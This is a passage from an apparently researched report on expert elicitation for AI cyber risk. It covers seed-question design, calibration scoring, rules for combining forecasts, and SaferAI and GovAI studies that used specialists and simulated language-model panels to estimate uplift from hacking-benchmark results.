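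Hanea and Nane think the best seeds are predictions that are on the same subject as the target questions and can be checked soon afterwards. Suppose a panel meets in November to estimate how many European children will be unvaccinated in 2030. It could also estimate the figures for recent years that the World Health Organization will publish in December. If no such figures are due, the analyst can use past values that the experts haven't seen, such as those in confidential reports on Salmonella outbreaks.

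When a problem is new, even past data may be lacking. Analysts studying a parasite that had only recently infected one species of oyster used seed questions about the same parasite in another oyster species and about a related parasite in the newly infected species. Nobody yet knows how well experts' skill carries over between neighbouring subjects like these. Hanea and Nane regard past values from a neighbouring subject as a last resort.

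The seeds should also require the same kind of thinking as the target questions. A question that tests only recall of a published figure is a poor seed, because the target questions require experts to combine several uncertainties. Hanea and Nane want seed and target questions to have exactly the same format. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other.

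Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 target questions. They base this on practical experience rather than research into fatigue. Only 11 of the 49 studies from 2006 to 2019 had at least 15 seed questions, and 21 had exactly ten.

The analyst should ask one or two specialists to help write and test the seeds, and keep them off the panel because they know the answers. The panel's background reading must not contain the answers. If experts answer remotely and the seeds are about the past, Hanea and Nane want a facilitator on the call while the experts answer them. They do not require this for predictions, because nobody can look up the answers.

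Relevance can conflict with independence. The most relevant seeds for a forecast of ransomware in Britain might be last quarter's ransomware figures for several British industries, but one large criminal campaign could affect them all. An analyst could probably reduce this dependence and stay on the subject by also asking about other types of quantity, such as ransom payments and the time companies take to recover. Calleo recommends recording each seed's region, period and type of quantity when designing the study, so that others can estimate the design effect later.

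### Questions about a single event

The classical model needs measurable quantities that can take many values. In studies of AI misuse, experts often estimate the probability of a single event, such as a criminal group gaining administrator control of a network. As with IDEA, the outcome can't show whether an expert's range for such a probability was right.

For a step that attackers repeat, the analyst can ask how many of 100 attempts would succeed and use past success counts as seeds. This is harder for rare events. Hanea and Nane give the example of an expert who expects one of ten coral reefs to become diseased. The only lower count is zero, but with a 5% quantile of zero, the model would imply a 5% chance of a negative number of diseased reefs. An expert asked how many billion-dollar worms will appear next year has a worse problem. Zero may be the right answer for both the 5% and the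 50% quantile, but the standard software requires the quantiles to differ.

Scoring experts on measurable quantities and then applying the weights to event probabilities is risky. Doing well on one type of question doesn't show that an expert will do well on the other, and Hanea and Nane advise against mixing the two.

Cooke proposed a separate calibration score for events. Experts place each event in one of ten probability bins, such as 0–10% or 10–20%. For each bin, the analyst compares the midpoint with the share of the bin's events that happened. If an expert puts 20 events in the 20–30% bin and ten of them happen, the observed rate is 50% instead of about 25%. The analyst measures this gap for each bin, adds up the results and again uses a chi-square distribution to get a p-value.

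This score requires many seed questions. *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions* (Hanea and Nane, 2019) quotes a rule of thumb that each bin should have enough events for at least four to happen and at least four not to happen, on average. By this rule, the 0–10% bin needs 80 events, and all ten bins together need 288. Hanea and Nane know of only a couple of real studies that have used the score.

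To cope with fewer seeds, an analyst can replace the chi-square distribution with one built from simulations. Hanea and Nane also tried a score that has an exact distribution. It compares the total number of events that happened with the number the expert's probabilities imply, so errors in different bins can cancel out. Suppose an expert puts ten events in the 0–10% bin and ten in the 90–100% bin, and then all of the first ten happen and none of the second ten do. The expected and actual totals are both ten, so the expert gets a perfect score despite being wrong about every event.

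Hanea and Nane tested the three scores on 84 people who had answered at least ten questions in the US intelligence forecasting tournament. The scores often agreed, but for a few people with more than 20 answers, the simulated and exact versions still differed by over 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The participants had given probabilities directly, and Hanea and Nane sorted them into bins afterwards, so the test doesn't show how people would do if they chose the bins themselves.

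The Brier score needs no bins and works with any number of questions. But it measures accuracy rather than calibration alone, and it depends on how hard the questions are. Two perfectly calibrated experts can therefore get different scores. One who gives a 50% chance to every toss of a fair coin gets 0.5 each time, while one who gives a 95% chance to events that happen 95% of the time averages about 0.1. An analyst can compare experts' scores fairly only if they answered the same questions.

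These methods can do little to test the very small probabilities that matter for disasters. Halstead and Righetti's median expert gave a 0.095% chance of trillion-dollar worm damage. With ten equal bins, that answer would go in the same bin as 9%, although a 9% chance would mean more than 90 times the expected damage. A narrower bin centred on 0.1% would separate the two answers, but by the same rule of thumb it would need 4,000 seed events.

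## Combining judgments, and whether weighting by past accuracy helps

Experts usually still disagree when a panel ends, but the people using their answers often want a single number. Cooke's weights can produce one, as can several simpler rules. The choice of rule can change the estimate severalfold, especially for rare disasters.

### Combining three probabilities

Suppose three experts estimate the chance that a worm built with AI will cause $100 billion in damage next year. They say 0.1%, 1% and 10%.

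The arithmetic mean of these answers is 3.7% and the median is 1%. Another rule uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The experts' odds are about 0.0010, 0.0101 and 0.1111. The geometric mean of the odds is the cube root of their product:

∛(0.0010 × 0.0101 × 0.1111) ≈ 0.0104

Converting this back to a probability gives 0.0104 ÷ 1.0104, or about 1.0%.

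With performance weighting, the result depends on who did best on the seed questions. If the experts get weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, in the same order as their answers, the weighted mean is about 1.3%. Reversing the weights raises it to 7.2%.

For more common events, the choice of rule matters much less. If the three answers were 30%, 40% and 60%, the mean and the geometric mean of the odds would both be about 43%, and the median would be 40%. With rare events, experts can differ by factors of ten or a hundred, and the rules can then give very different results.

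The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest answer. If the first expert changed 0.1% to 0.001%, the mean would still be 3.7%, but the geometric mean of the odds would fall to 0.2%. If the third expert instead changed 10% to 30%, the mean would rise to 10.4% and the geometric mean of the odds only to 1.6%. The median would stay at 1% in both cases. An answer of zero would make the geometric mean of the odds zero, regardless of the other answers.

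The right rule depends on why the experts disagree. If they hold three incompatible theories of how worms spread, and the analyst thinks each is equally likely to be true, the laws of probability give the arithmetic mean, 3.7%. But if all three looked at the same evidence and made random errors that multiplied or divided the true figure, the geometric mean is more sensible, because large upward errors would inflate the arithmetic mean.

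If the experts have different evidence, every kind of average can be badly wrong. For example, suppose two investigators both start with an estimate of 1%, and each finds a separate clue that raises their estimate to 10%. Any average of the two answers is 10%, but if the clues are independent, someone who knew both should put the chance at about 55%. Letting the investigators share their clues before they answer avoids this problem.

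Weights can also come from the experts' opinions of each other. The survey *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise* (Martini and Sprenger, 2015) includes models in which group members revise their beliefs according to how much they respect one another. Such weights seem hard to justify for a risk panel, since Burgman and colleagues found that status is a poor guide to accuracy.

### Combining whole distributions

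When experts give quantiles rather than a single probability, the analyst can average either their distributions or their quantiles. Averaging the distributions gives the linear pool that Cooke's model uses. SaferAI's simulation also does this, with equal weights, by picking an expert at random for each run.

Averaging quantiles is easier. The analyst separately averages the experts' 5% quantiles, their medians and their 95% quantiles. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) shows that this can produce an interval that the experts themselves consider very unlikely to contain the answer. If one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, the averaged interval runs from 5 to 6. A linear pool would keep probability on both of the original intervals.

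Averaging the endpoints of the experts' intervals gives an interval of their average width, however far apart they lie. If the experts are overconfident and their intervals are too narrow, the combined interval usually will be too. In a linear pool, disagreement between experts widens the combined interval, which partly makes up for their overconfidence.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared quantile averaging with the equally weighted linear pool on the 33 professional studies in which most experts had failed the calibration test. Quantile averaging had a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 of the studies, and below 0.001 in nine. The linear pool scored below 0.05 in only one.

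Pooling distributions also improves best guesses. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their pooled distribution was close to 200, with or without performance weights.

Across 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians typically gave 1.46 times the error of taking the median of an equally weighted pool of their distributions, and 1.65 times the error of using a performance-weighted pool. Pooling with equal weights therefore reduced the typical error by about 32%, and weighting by performance increased the reduction to about 39%. Most of the improvement came from pooling, which needs no seed questions. The extra gain from weighting may be overestimated, because the analysts calculated the weights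 from the same seed questions used to measure the error.

### Testing the weights

The main difficulty in judging Cooke's model is that an in-sample test scores a combination on the same seed questions that determined its weights, which gives performance weighting an advantage. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviewed 45 panels from the method's first 17 years and found that performance weighting did better than equal weighting in-sample. The panels had from 4 to 77 experts and from 5 to 55 seed questions.

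The 33 later studies were more alike and better funded than the earlier ones. When scored on the same questions used to set the weights, performance weighting had a higher combined score (calibration times information) than equal weighting in 32 of them, and its score was typically 3.4 times as high. Even giving all the weight to the best expert typically produced a score 1.8 times as high as equal weighting.

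Ideally, researchers would test the weighted combination against the answers to the target questions, but these rarely become known in time. Researchers therefore use cross-validation, calculating the weights from some of the seed questions (the training set) and scoring the combination on the rest (the test set).

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the model on questions not used to set the weights. He left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the omitted one. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, split the seed questions in each of 13 larger studies in half and used each half to predict the other.

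Justin Eggstaff, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani later tried every possible division of the seeds in 62 studies, some of which were parts of larger ones. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) summarises their results. Colson and Cooke then used training sets with 80% of the seeds, because smaller ones made the weights unstable. For a study with ten seeds, they averaged the scores over all 45 possible training sets of eight. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended this test to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seeds.

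| Test | Seeds used for the weights | Performance weighting did better in | Typical ratio of its score to equal weighting's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colson and Cooke, in-sample | All | 32 of 33 studies | 3.4 |
| Clemen | All but one | 9 of 14 studies | – |
| Cooke, 2008 | Half | 20 of 26 comparisons | – |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible subset | 45 of 62 studies | 2.5 |
| Colson and Cooke, cross-validated | 80% | 26 of 33 studies | 1.4 |
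| Cooke and colleagues, cross-validated | 80% | 42 of 49 studies | 1.6 |

In the same 33 studies, performance weighting's typical advantage shrinks from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4 when the weights are tested on seed questions that weren't used to set them. Performance weighting still does better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two rules were equally good, a result at least that strong would occur only about once in a thousand times.

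The last test includes the same 33 studies, so it only partly confirms the earlier one. The 16 newer studies are more informative. If the results for the first 33 stayed the same, performance weighting must have performed better in all 16.

Performance weighting's advantage over equal weighting comes from its narrower, more informative distributions, which make up for slightly lower calibration. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on new seed questions was 0.43 for performance weighting and 0.54 for equal weighting. Both are good, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5. An official who mainly fears missing a disaster might reasonably prefer the wider distribution that equal weighting gives.

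The benefit also depends on having at least one very good expert. Performance weighting typically scored 2.1 times as high as equal weighting on new seeds when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, but only 1.2 times as high when it was lower. Results for single studies varied even more. In Colson and Cooke's test, the ratio of the two scores was 7.5 for a study of errors by flight crews but 0.44 for one on the effectiveness of surgery, although performance weighting had scored higher in-sample in both.

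These comparisons use the model's own scores, which might favour it. Eggstaff and colleagues also checked which median was closer to the truth on new seeds, and performance weighting won 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions came from reusing the same 62 studies, so they are weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be. A 1996 comparison that Cooke cites found no significant difference in how close the medians were to the truth.

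### The dispute over leaving one seed out

Clemen's result of 9 wins out of 14 is weak evidence either way, since chance alone would produce at least 9 wins about 21% of the time. Cooke argues that the test was also unfair, because it removed a seed, recalculated the experts' weights without it, and then scored the new combination on that seed. Removing a seed raises the weight of experts who did badly on it and lowers the weight of those who did well.

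Cooke illustrates this with two experts who predict tosses of a coin. One gives heads a probability of 80% and the other 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have done equally well, so a simple weighting rule gives them equal weights and the combined probability of tails is 50%. Leaving out one of the tails gives the first expert four times the weight of the second. The combined probability of tails falls to 32%, and the test scores that forecast on the omitted toss, which came up tails. Leaving out one of the heads causes the same error in reverse. Over ten tosses, these errors reduce the probability that the combination gives to the actual results by a factor of almost 100.

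Splitting the seeds in half avoids much of this problem. Cooke calculates that 20 or more wins in 26 comparisons would occur by chance 0.12% of the time. But the comparisons were not independent, because each study supplied two with the same experts. Performance weighting won both halves in nine studies, lost both in two and won one half in the other two. Excluding the split studies, at least nine wins out of eleven would occur by chance about 3% of the time, which still favours performance weighting, but less strongly.

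Other researchers who left out one seed at a time got mixed results. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weighting in 28 studies, but no significant difference in a later analysis of 40. Colson and Cooke report that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from those in the original studies. They corrected some minor errors in Eggstaff's version of the program, then checked their own against the standard software.

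### Do ten seeds reveal who is better?

Opponents of performance weighting argue that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure. With few seeds, an analyst may give most of the weight to someone who was just lucky. Cooke's own calculations illustrate this risk by comparing a perfectly calibrated expert with a severely overconfident one, whose 90% intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert has a 24% chance of getting the higher calibration score with five seeds, and a 14% chance with ten.

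The weights can also change sharply depending on which seeds are used to calculate them. In a study of how radioactive material spreads through the air, with 23 seeds, one expert's weight varied between 0.41 and 1 depending on which seed was left out. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 seeds, eight experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 possible training sets, and seven of them received no weight in some sets and all of it in others. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the weighting method, but not any particular set of weights.

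Cooke and colleagues also tested whether chance could explain the differences between experts. For each of the 49 studies, they shuffled the answers to each seed question among the panel's members, so that each "scrambled expert" had a random mixture of the panel's answers. They repeated this 1,000 times. If the real experts differed only by luck, the original panels should resemble the scrambled ones. For example, the panel's average calibration score should be above the 95th percentile of the scrambled averages in two or three studies, but it was in 20. They estimate that chance could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

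So most panels do contain better and worse experts. Equal weights could still do better than weights based on past accuracy, though, because ten seeds may be too few to rank the experts reliably. Cooke and colleagues are therefore wrong to argue that rejecting chance as the explanation for differences between experts also rejects the claim that equal weighting is at least as good. The cross-validation results are more direct evidence on that claim.

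Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, questioned whether weighting experts is worthwhile. Cooke (2015) objected, in a reply with the same title, that they had not used the large public collection of data on expert performance. Bolger and Rowe responded that only experimental evidence could settle the matter.

Their demand is reasonable, because the professional studies were not designed as experiments. The analysts chose the experts and seed questions for each study, and cross-validation shows only that skill carries over from one seed question to another, not to the target questions. In AI, the target questions probably differ more from the seed questions than they do in studies of volcanoes or food poisoning.

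### Honest answers and proper scores

Clemen also asked whether the model rewards experts for giving their honest opinion on each question. A scoring rule is proper if experts get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The Brier score is proper for each answer separately, whereas Cooke's score is proper only for a whole set of answers, and only in the long run.

This leaves some room for gaming. Suppose an expert knows the answers to all 20 seeds and gives narrow intervals around them. If ten answers fall above the expert's medians, ten fall below, and none fall outside the intervals, the calibration score would be 0.24. The expert could raise it to 1 by deliberately leaving one answer above its interval and another below. But this requires already knowing the answers, which a good choice of seeds should prevent.

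Cooke replies that adding up proper scores for single answers can reward bad calibration. In his example, two forecasters each give the chance of rain on 1,000 days, using 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% for 100 days each. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, as it rains on 5 of the days given 5%, 15 of those given 15%, and so on. For the second, it never rains on the days given less than 50% and always rains on the others. The second forecaster scores better, 0.835 against 0.665, on a version of the Brier score where higher is better.

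The second forecaster is arguably more useful, because anyone who noticed the pattern could predict the weather perfectly. But a risk model uses the probabilities as given, so with this forecaster's 45% it would predict rain on 45 of 100 days that were all dry. Cooke's score therefore suits a panel whose numbers go straight into a calculation, while a proper score is better for finding people who can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

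### Why simple averages are hard to beat

In economics, simple averages of forecasts often do as well as elaborate weights based on past accuracy. Clemen (1989) notes in *Combining forecasts* that Blue Chip Economic Enterprises' consensus forecasts of the American economy, published since 1976, were generally considered among the most accurate. In his exchange with Cooke, he compares equal weighting to an index fund that stock-market gurus never seem able to beat.

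One reason is that estimating the weights introduces errors of its own. If two forecasters are equally accurate and make independent errors, equal weights are best, and they halve the variance of the error compared with using one forecaster alone. If one forecaster has a short run of luck and an analyst responds by using weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the variance is 36% higher than with equal weights.

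Diebold, Mora and Shin (2026) found in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* that averaging 5 to 10 representative forecasters gave most of the benefit of averaging a larger group.

Weighting has more to offer in Cooke's studies because the experts differ more. In the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. The economics results also mostly concern how close a single forecast comes to the truth, while Cooke's model aims for distributions that are both reliable and narrow. Equal weighting is therefore a strong default, and performance weighting should have to beat it on new seeds in the study at hand. Colson and Cooke similarly suggest that the analyst might use equal weights if performance weights win in-sample but lose in cross-validation.

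### Averaging best guesses of damage

A simple average is much riskier when experts give single best guesses of a quantity that has no upper limit. If three experts guess that a worm would cause $1 billion, $10 billion and $1 trillion in damage, the average is $337 billion, almost all of it due to the third expert's guess.

*Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) argues that adding more experts can make the average of their point forecasts worse. The errors in these forecasts appear to be very fat-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are common enough to dominate the average. A larger panel is more likely to include someone who is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Cooke therefore advises against combining point forecasts at all. When experts give distributions instead, larger and more diverse panels do help.

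Cooke's earlier conference paper, *Wisdom or Madness* (2025), covers 10,189 forecasts by 698 experts on 40 panels. When Cooke averaged the experts' medians for each question, one result was wrong by eight orders of magnitude. Larger panels had slightly larger average errors, though the relationship was weak.

Across the 49 studies described earlier, averaging the experts' medians gave a mean error of 1,472 times the true value. The mean error was 3.8 times the true value with the median of the equally weighted pool and 2.2 times with performance weights. A few extreme cases account for most of this difference. For a typical question, averaging the medians increased the error by a factor of only about 1.5.

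Other data suggest that the problem is often milder. In *Fat Tails in Human Judgment*, Lobo and Yao (2025) examined more than 169,000 estimates and forecasts in 73 data sets. Large errors were more common than a bell curve predicts, but the best-fitting curves still have averages that stabilize as the sample grows. For such cases, they propose averaging the mean and the median of the estimates. Cooke's warning seems more relevant to AI risk, because his experts often estimated quantities whose size they hardly knew, as do experts who estimate the damage from a future cyberattack.

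Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so one expert can shift their average only by a limited amount. But when an analyst multiplies a probability by a fat-tailed estimate of damage, one expert can distort the average of the products without limit.

### Choosing a rule, or leaving the answers apart

If a panel has no seed questions, an equally weighted pool of distributions is the most defensible choice for quantities such as damage or the number of attacks. It has a good record on calibration, and it allows for the possibility that a worried minority is right. The arithmetic mean does the same for the probability of a single event. It suits decisions based on expected losses, provided the analyst has checked that the highest answer isn't a mistake.

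The median is better if some experts may have misread the question or have an interest in the result, since one extreme answer barely affects it. This is a drawback when the extreme answer is well founded. For example, the median of 0.1%, 1% and 10% would still be 1% if the third expert had discovered a new kind of worm and said 90%. The geometric mean of the odds is reasonable when the experts have the same evidence and differ mainly through random error, and nobody has answered zero. Quantile averaging is hard to defend for estimating uncertainty, given its results in the 33 studies.

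Performance weighting is worth the effort when the seed questions closely resemble the target questions, at least one expert does very well on the seeds, and the weights beat equal weighting on seeds that weren't used to set them. None of the tests described here covered tiny probabilities of single events. So for the three experts' estimates of a worm causing $100 billion in damage, weights based on ordinary seeds would be largely a guess, even though they could move the combined estimate from 1.3% to 7.2%.

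Sometimes an analyst should report the experts' estimates without combining them. Suppose the three experts put the chance of such a worm at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and an official will restrict an AI model if the chance exceeds 2%. The mean, 3.7%, is above this threshold, but the median and the geometric mean of the odds are below it. The choice of combining rule would then decide the policy, and the official couldn't tell this from a single number. It is more useful to report all three estimates, why they differ, and what evidence might show who is right. If the threshold were 0.05%, the choice of rule wouldn't matter, because all three estimates would exceed it.

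The same applies when experts disagree about how the world works and the combined figure falls between their views. Robert Bordley, commenting on Cooke's article, points out that correctly combining fat-tailed forecasts can produce a distribution with several peaks. If one expert expects defenders to stop nearly every worm and another expects them to stop almost none, a best estimate halfway between is an outcome neither thinks likely. An official could prepare for both possibilities, but only if the report shows them separately.

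## What cyber specialists inferred from hacking tests

In at least three studies, two by SaferAI and one by GovAI, cybersecurity specialists have used AI results on hacking tests to estimate real-world harm. Each study had few participants, so the average estimates could easily change with a different group, but the participants' reasons show what their estimates depend on.

### The Cybench pilot

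In SaferAI's March 2025 pilot, Murray and colleagues asked cyber specialists about one step of an imagined attack in which a criminal group tricks employees of a very large American company into letting it in, installs malware, then steals data or money. The specialists estimated the chance that the group would create the malware and get it to run, assuming that the earlier steps had worked and that the group had full access to an AI model's abilities. Their baseline was 25%, which forecasters in another study had estimated as the chance without AI.

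Five Cybench tasks represented five levels of AI ability. The benchmark records how long the fastest human team took to solve each task, which gives a rough measure of difficulty. For each task, the specialists assumed that it was the hardest one the model could solve. Their average final answers were:

| Task | Fastest human time | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse a malicious script | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
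| Exploit a memory flaw in a program | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Get round a filter on what users can type | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Escape from a restricted software environment | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Get past a website's firewall | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues fitted a curve to these answers. They concluded that the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%. If the specialists were right about what solving the tasks implies, the second range is the relevant one today, because the models that solved Zero Energy could presumably solve most of Cybench.

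Very few people produced these figures. Of the 20 specialists invited, 11 accepted, nine attended the two-hour online workshop, and two of those left after an hour. Seven answered every question, and Murray and colleagues used all seven people's answers for the two easiest tasks. For the other tasks, they excluded two people who had misunderstood the question, which left three from group A and two from group B.

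The specialists also had just 15 minutes per task. They spent seven and a half minutes reading a summary and making a first estimate, five minutes discussing it, and two and a half revising it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had helped write the summaries, and one of Cybench's creators had checked them.

### Why the two groups disagreed

Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Its members found the hardest tasks impressive and fairly realistic. One of them said that even decent attackers try hard to avoid the kind of firewall in the last task.

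Group B saw the tasks as isolated puzzles, whereas developing real malware involves many problems that affect one another, and few criminals know how to build a model into a working system. One member admitted being unable to solve the fourth task in four hours but raised their estimate only to 33%, adding that "building LLM tools is still hard". On the last task, the same person decided to give less weight to the puzzle's difficulty and more to whether it resembled a real network.

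The disagreement is about why 75% of attempts fail without AI. A model that can solve technical problems should prevent many of the failures if the criminals fail because they can't solve those problems themselves, but far fewer if they fail because they are badly organised or the company detects them. The 25% baseline doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so two specialists could accept it and still expect very different effects from the same model.

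Each group carried its view from one task to the next. On the fourth task, discussion widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 to 25 percentage points, mainly because one member of group A went from 40% to 55%. On the second, third and fifth tasks, discussion changed the gap by less than two points. Most of the difference already appeared in people's first estimates, though by then they had heard their group discuss the earlier tasks.

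For the hardest task, the five final answers were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. If the five specialists had been independent and chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval for the average specialist's view would run from about 35% to 81%. But the members of each group had influenced one another, so the pilot is closer to a sample of two opinions. The average also depends on who stayed. It was 58%, but it would have been about 51% with two people from group A and three from group B.

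Some participants said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty made them feel they should raise their estimate each time. Some increase is logical, since a model that can solve a harder task should be at least as useful, but the order may have exaggerated it. Even so, two of the three remaining members of group A gave a lower estimate for the third task than for the second. One found the third task more tedious than creative, and the other doubted that its main trick was directly useful. Both apparently judged the task by itself rather than as the upper limit of what the model could do. Showing each specialist only one or two tasks, chosen at random, would show how much the order matters but would require many more specialists.

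So we can't tell from the pilot how many specialists share group A's view, and its curve is a poor basis for a precise threshold. But the pilot does show that informed people can disagree about whether a model with a given test result would more than double a criminal's chance of success.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

For SaferAI's larger study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The nine specialists estimated the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against companies with 75 to 250 employees by criminal groups of about ten people with roughly $1 million in resources. They estimated six probabilities and four amounts: the number of groups, the attempts per group, the ransom and the victim's recovery costs.

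The specialists disagreed much more about the amounts than about the probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 100%. In the model, attackers without AI had a 60% chance of getting in, 50% of running their software, 70% of gaining higher privileges, 65% of spreading through the network and 80% of encrypting the files, so their chance of completing all five steps was about 11%. Even an AI that never failed at any step could therefore increase the number of successful attacks only about ninefold, whereas the number of groups or attempts has no such limit.

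The specialists disagreed about the number of groups because they had different ideas of what keeps newcomers out. Some said the main barrier is trust, not skill. LockBit, a large ransomware organisation, asked its partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and AI doesn't help with that. Others thought newcomers could work alone, using old, public ransomware code. Some replied that a threat is more credible when it comes from a group the victim has heard of.

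They also disagreed about the number of attempts. AI could do much of the slow technical work, but a group might not want to attack more often if that would attract the police. Some of the strongest disagreement was about the chance that a victim pays, which is about 30% without AI. Several specialists doubted that they could infer anything about a model's ability to negotiate from a hacking test.

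Some answers suggest that specialists struggled with the task. One gave an estimate that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability, which may have been careless or may reflect a belief that the benchmark is irrelevant to that step.

Murray and colleagues checked whether specialists gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation, which measures how people respond to disagreement rather than how accurate they are, varied from 0.08 for one specialist to 0.8 for another and averaged 0.38.

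The best AI of October 2025 increased the estimated annual harm in seven of the nine scenarios. An AI model that could solve every task in both benchmarks increased it further. With the October 2025 AI, estimated harm rose most for phishing by amateurs, because AI could already write personalised emails and research the people receiving them. No single factor, such as the number of attackers or their chance of success, explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

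In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by the most capable states, AI seemed to reduce the harm. Language models produced these estimates, and their output included the reason that unreliable AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But part of the reduction came from how they stated uncertainty. In the earlier example of criminal groups, a best guess of 4 attempts a year and a range of 1 to 19 gave a mean of 6. If an estimator keeps the best guess at 4 for attackers with AI but narrows the range to 3 to 5, the mean falls to 4 and the estimated harm drops by a third.

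The estimates for "current" AI also depended on a rough conversion from test scores. The best system on BountyBench had detected five flaws, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. Murray and colleagues added these ranks to get 113. Since the numbers from 1 to 14 add to 105, they treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and nothing harder. It had found only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

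### Language models as estimators

SaferAI used language models because suitable people are hard to find. A language model can also answer thousands of questions in the time it takes to arrange one meeting. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, also notes that there are few experts overall, that few specialists understand both AI development and the area at risk, and that elicitation is expensive.

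In the nine-scenario study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered as five invented specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. Before relying on this method, Murray and colleagues checked that the simulated specialists could recognise which Cybench tasks were hard and that they gave higher risk estimates for more capable AI. A human specialist later reviewed all the simulated specialists' estimates of AI's effect for implausible values.

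For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues compared the specialists simulated by language models with nine human specialists. The simulated specialists' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%, but their estimates of amounts were up to 70% lower. Because the amounts are multiplied together, a 70% shortfall in two of them would make the total about 11 times smaller. In some comparisons, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times as large as the simulated specialists'. If the language models' estimates were similarly low for the eight scenarios that they estimated alone, those results are much lower than a human panel would have given.

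The simulated specialists also agreed with one another more than the humans did, and sometimes gave a lower risk estimate for a harder task. As AI became more capable, the humans saw a growing chance of extreme losses, but the language models' uncertainty followed no clear pattern. A second round did not noticeably improve the models' estimates.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested the idea more thoroughly. Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's nine-scenario study. They asked a panel of simulated specialists to estimate one AI system's hidden score on a hacking benchmark from the other systems' scores. On three benchmarks, panels simulated with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers removed the names of the systems and benchmarks, the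 panels lost most of their skill, so they had been using what they knew about particular AI systems.

This is good evidence that language models can predict test scores, but much weaker evidence that they can predict crime, because a panel could know every system's Cybench score without knowing whether the skills Cybench tests are useful to a ransomware gang.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the Cybench pilot with simulated specialists. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by 5.0 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates, which differed from group A's by 12.8 points on average. The two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1 must have differed from group B by at least 11.6. If only group B had taken part, GPT-5.1's same answers would have looked much worse. Agreement with people can't show that a language model is right when the people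 disagree and nobody knows the answer.

A repeat of the ransomware study was more useful because it exposed an ambiguous question. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. The question was about the amount paid when a victim pays, but four of the five simulated specialists on each panel started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. Their written reasoning revealed the misunderstanding. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability. An analyst could use simulated panels to find ambiguous questions before asking human experts, even if the language models' estimates are not accurate enough to use.

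However, the simulated panels are a poor guide to uncertainty. When they predicted benchmark scores, their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. In the ransomware study, changing the invented specialist while keeping the same language model altered first-round estimates by 2.4 percentage points on average, and changing the language model altered them by 4.8. After the panels received feedback, changing the specialist altered estimates by only 0.5 points, but changing the language model still altered them by 4.4. Five invented specialists played by one language model are therefore closer to one person answering five times than to five people. Using several language models would capture the uncertainty better, though they may share mistakes because they were trained on similar text.

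### GovAI's worm survey

Halstead and Righetti built their survey around a hypothetical test result in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop an elite exploit. They chose this ability because they think developing such an exploit is the main obstacle to launching a destructive worm. The worms WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and appeared within three months of the exploits leaking in April 2017.

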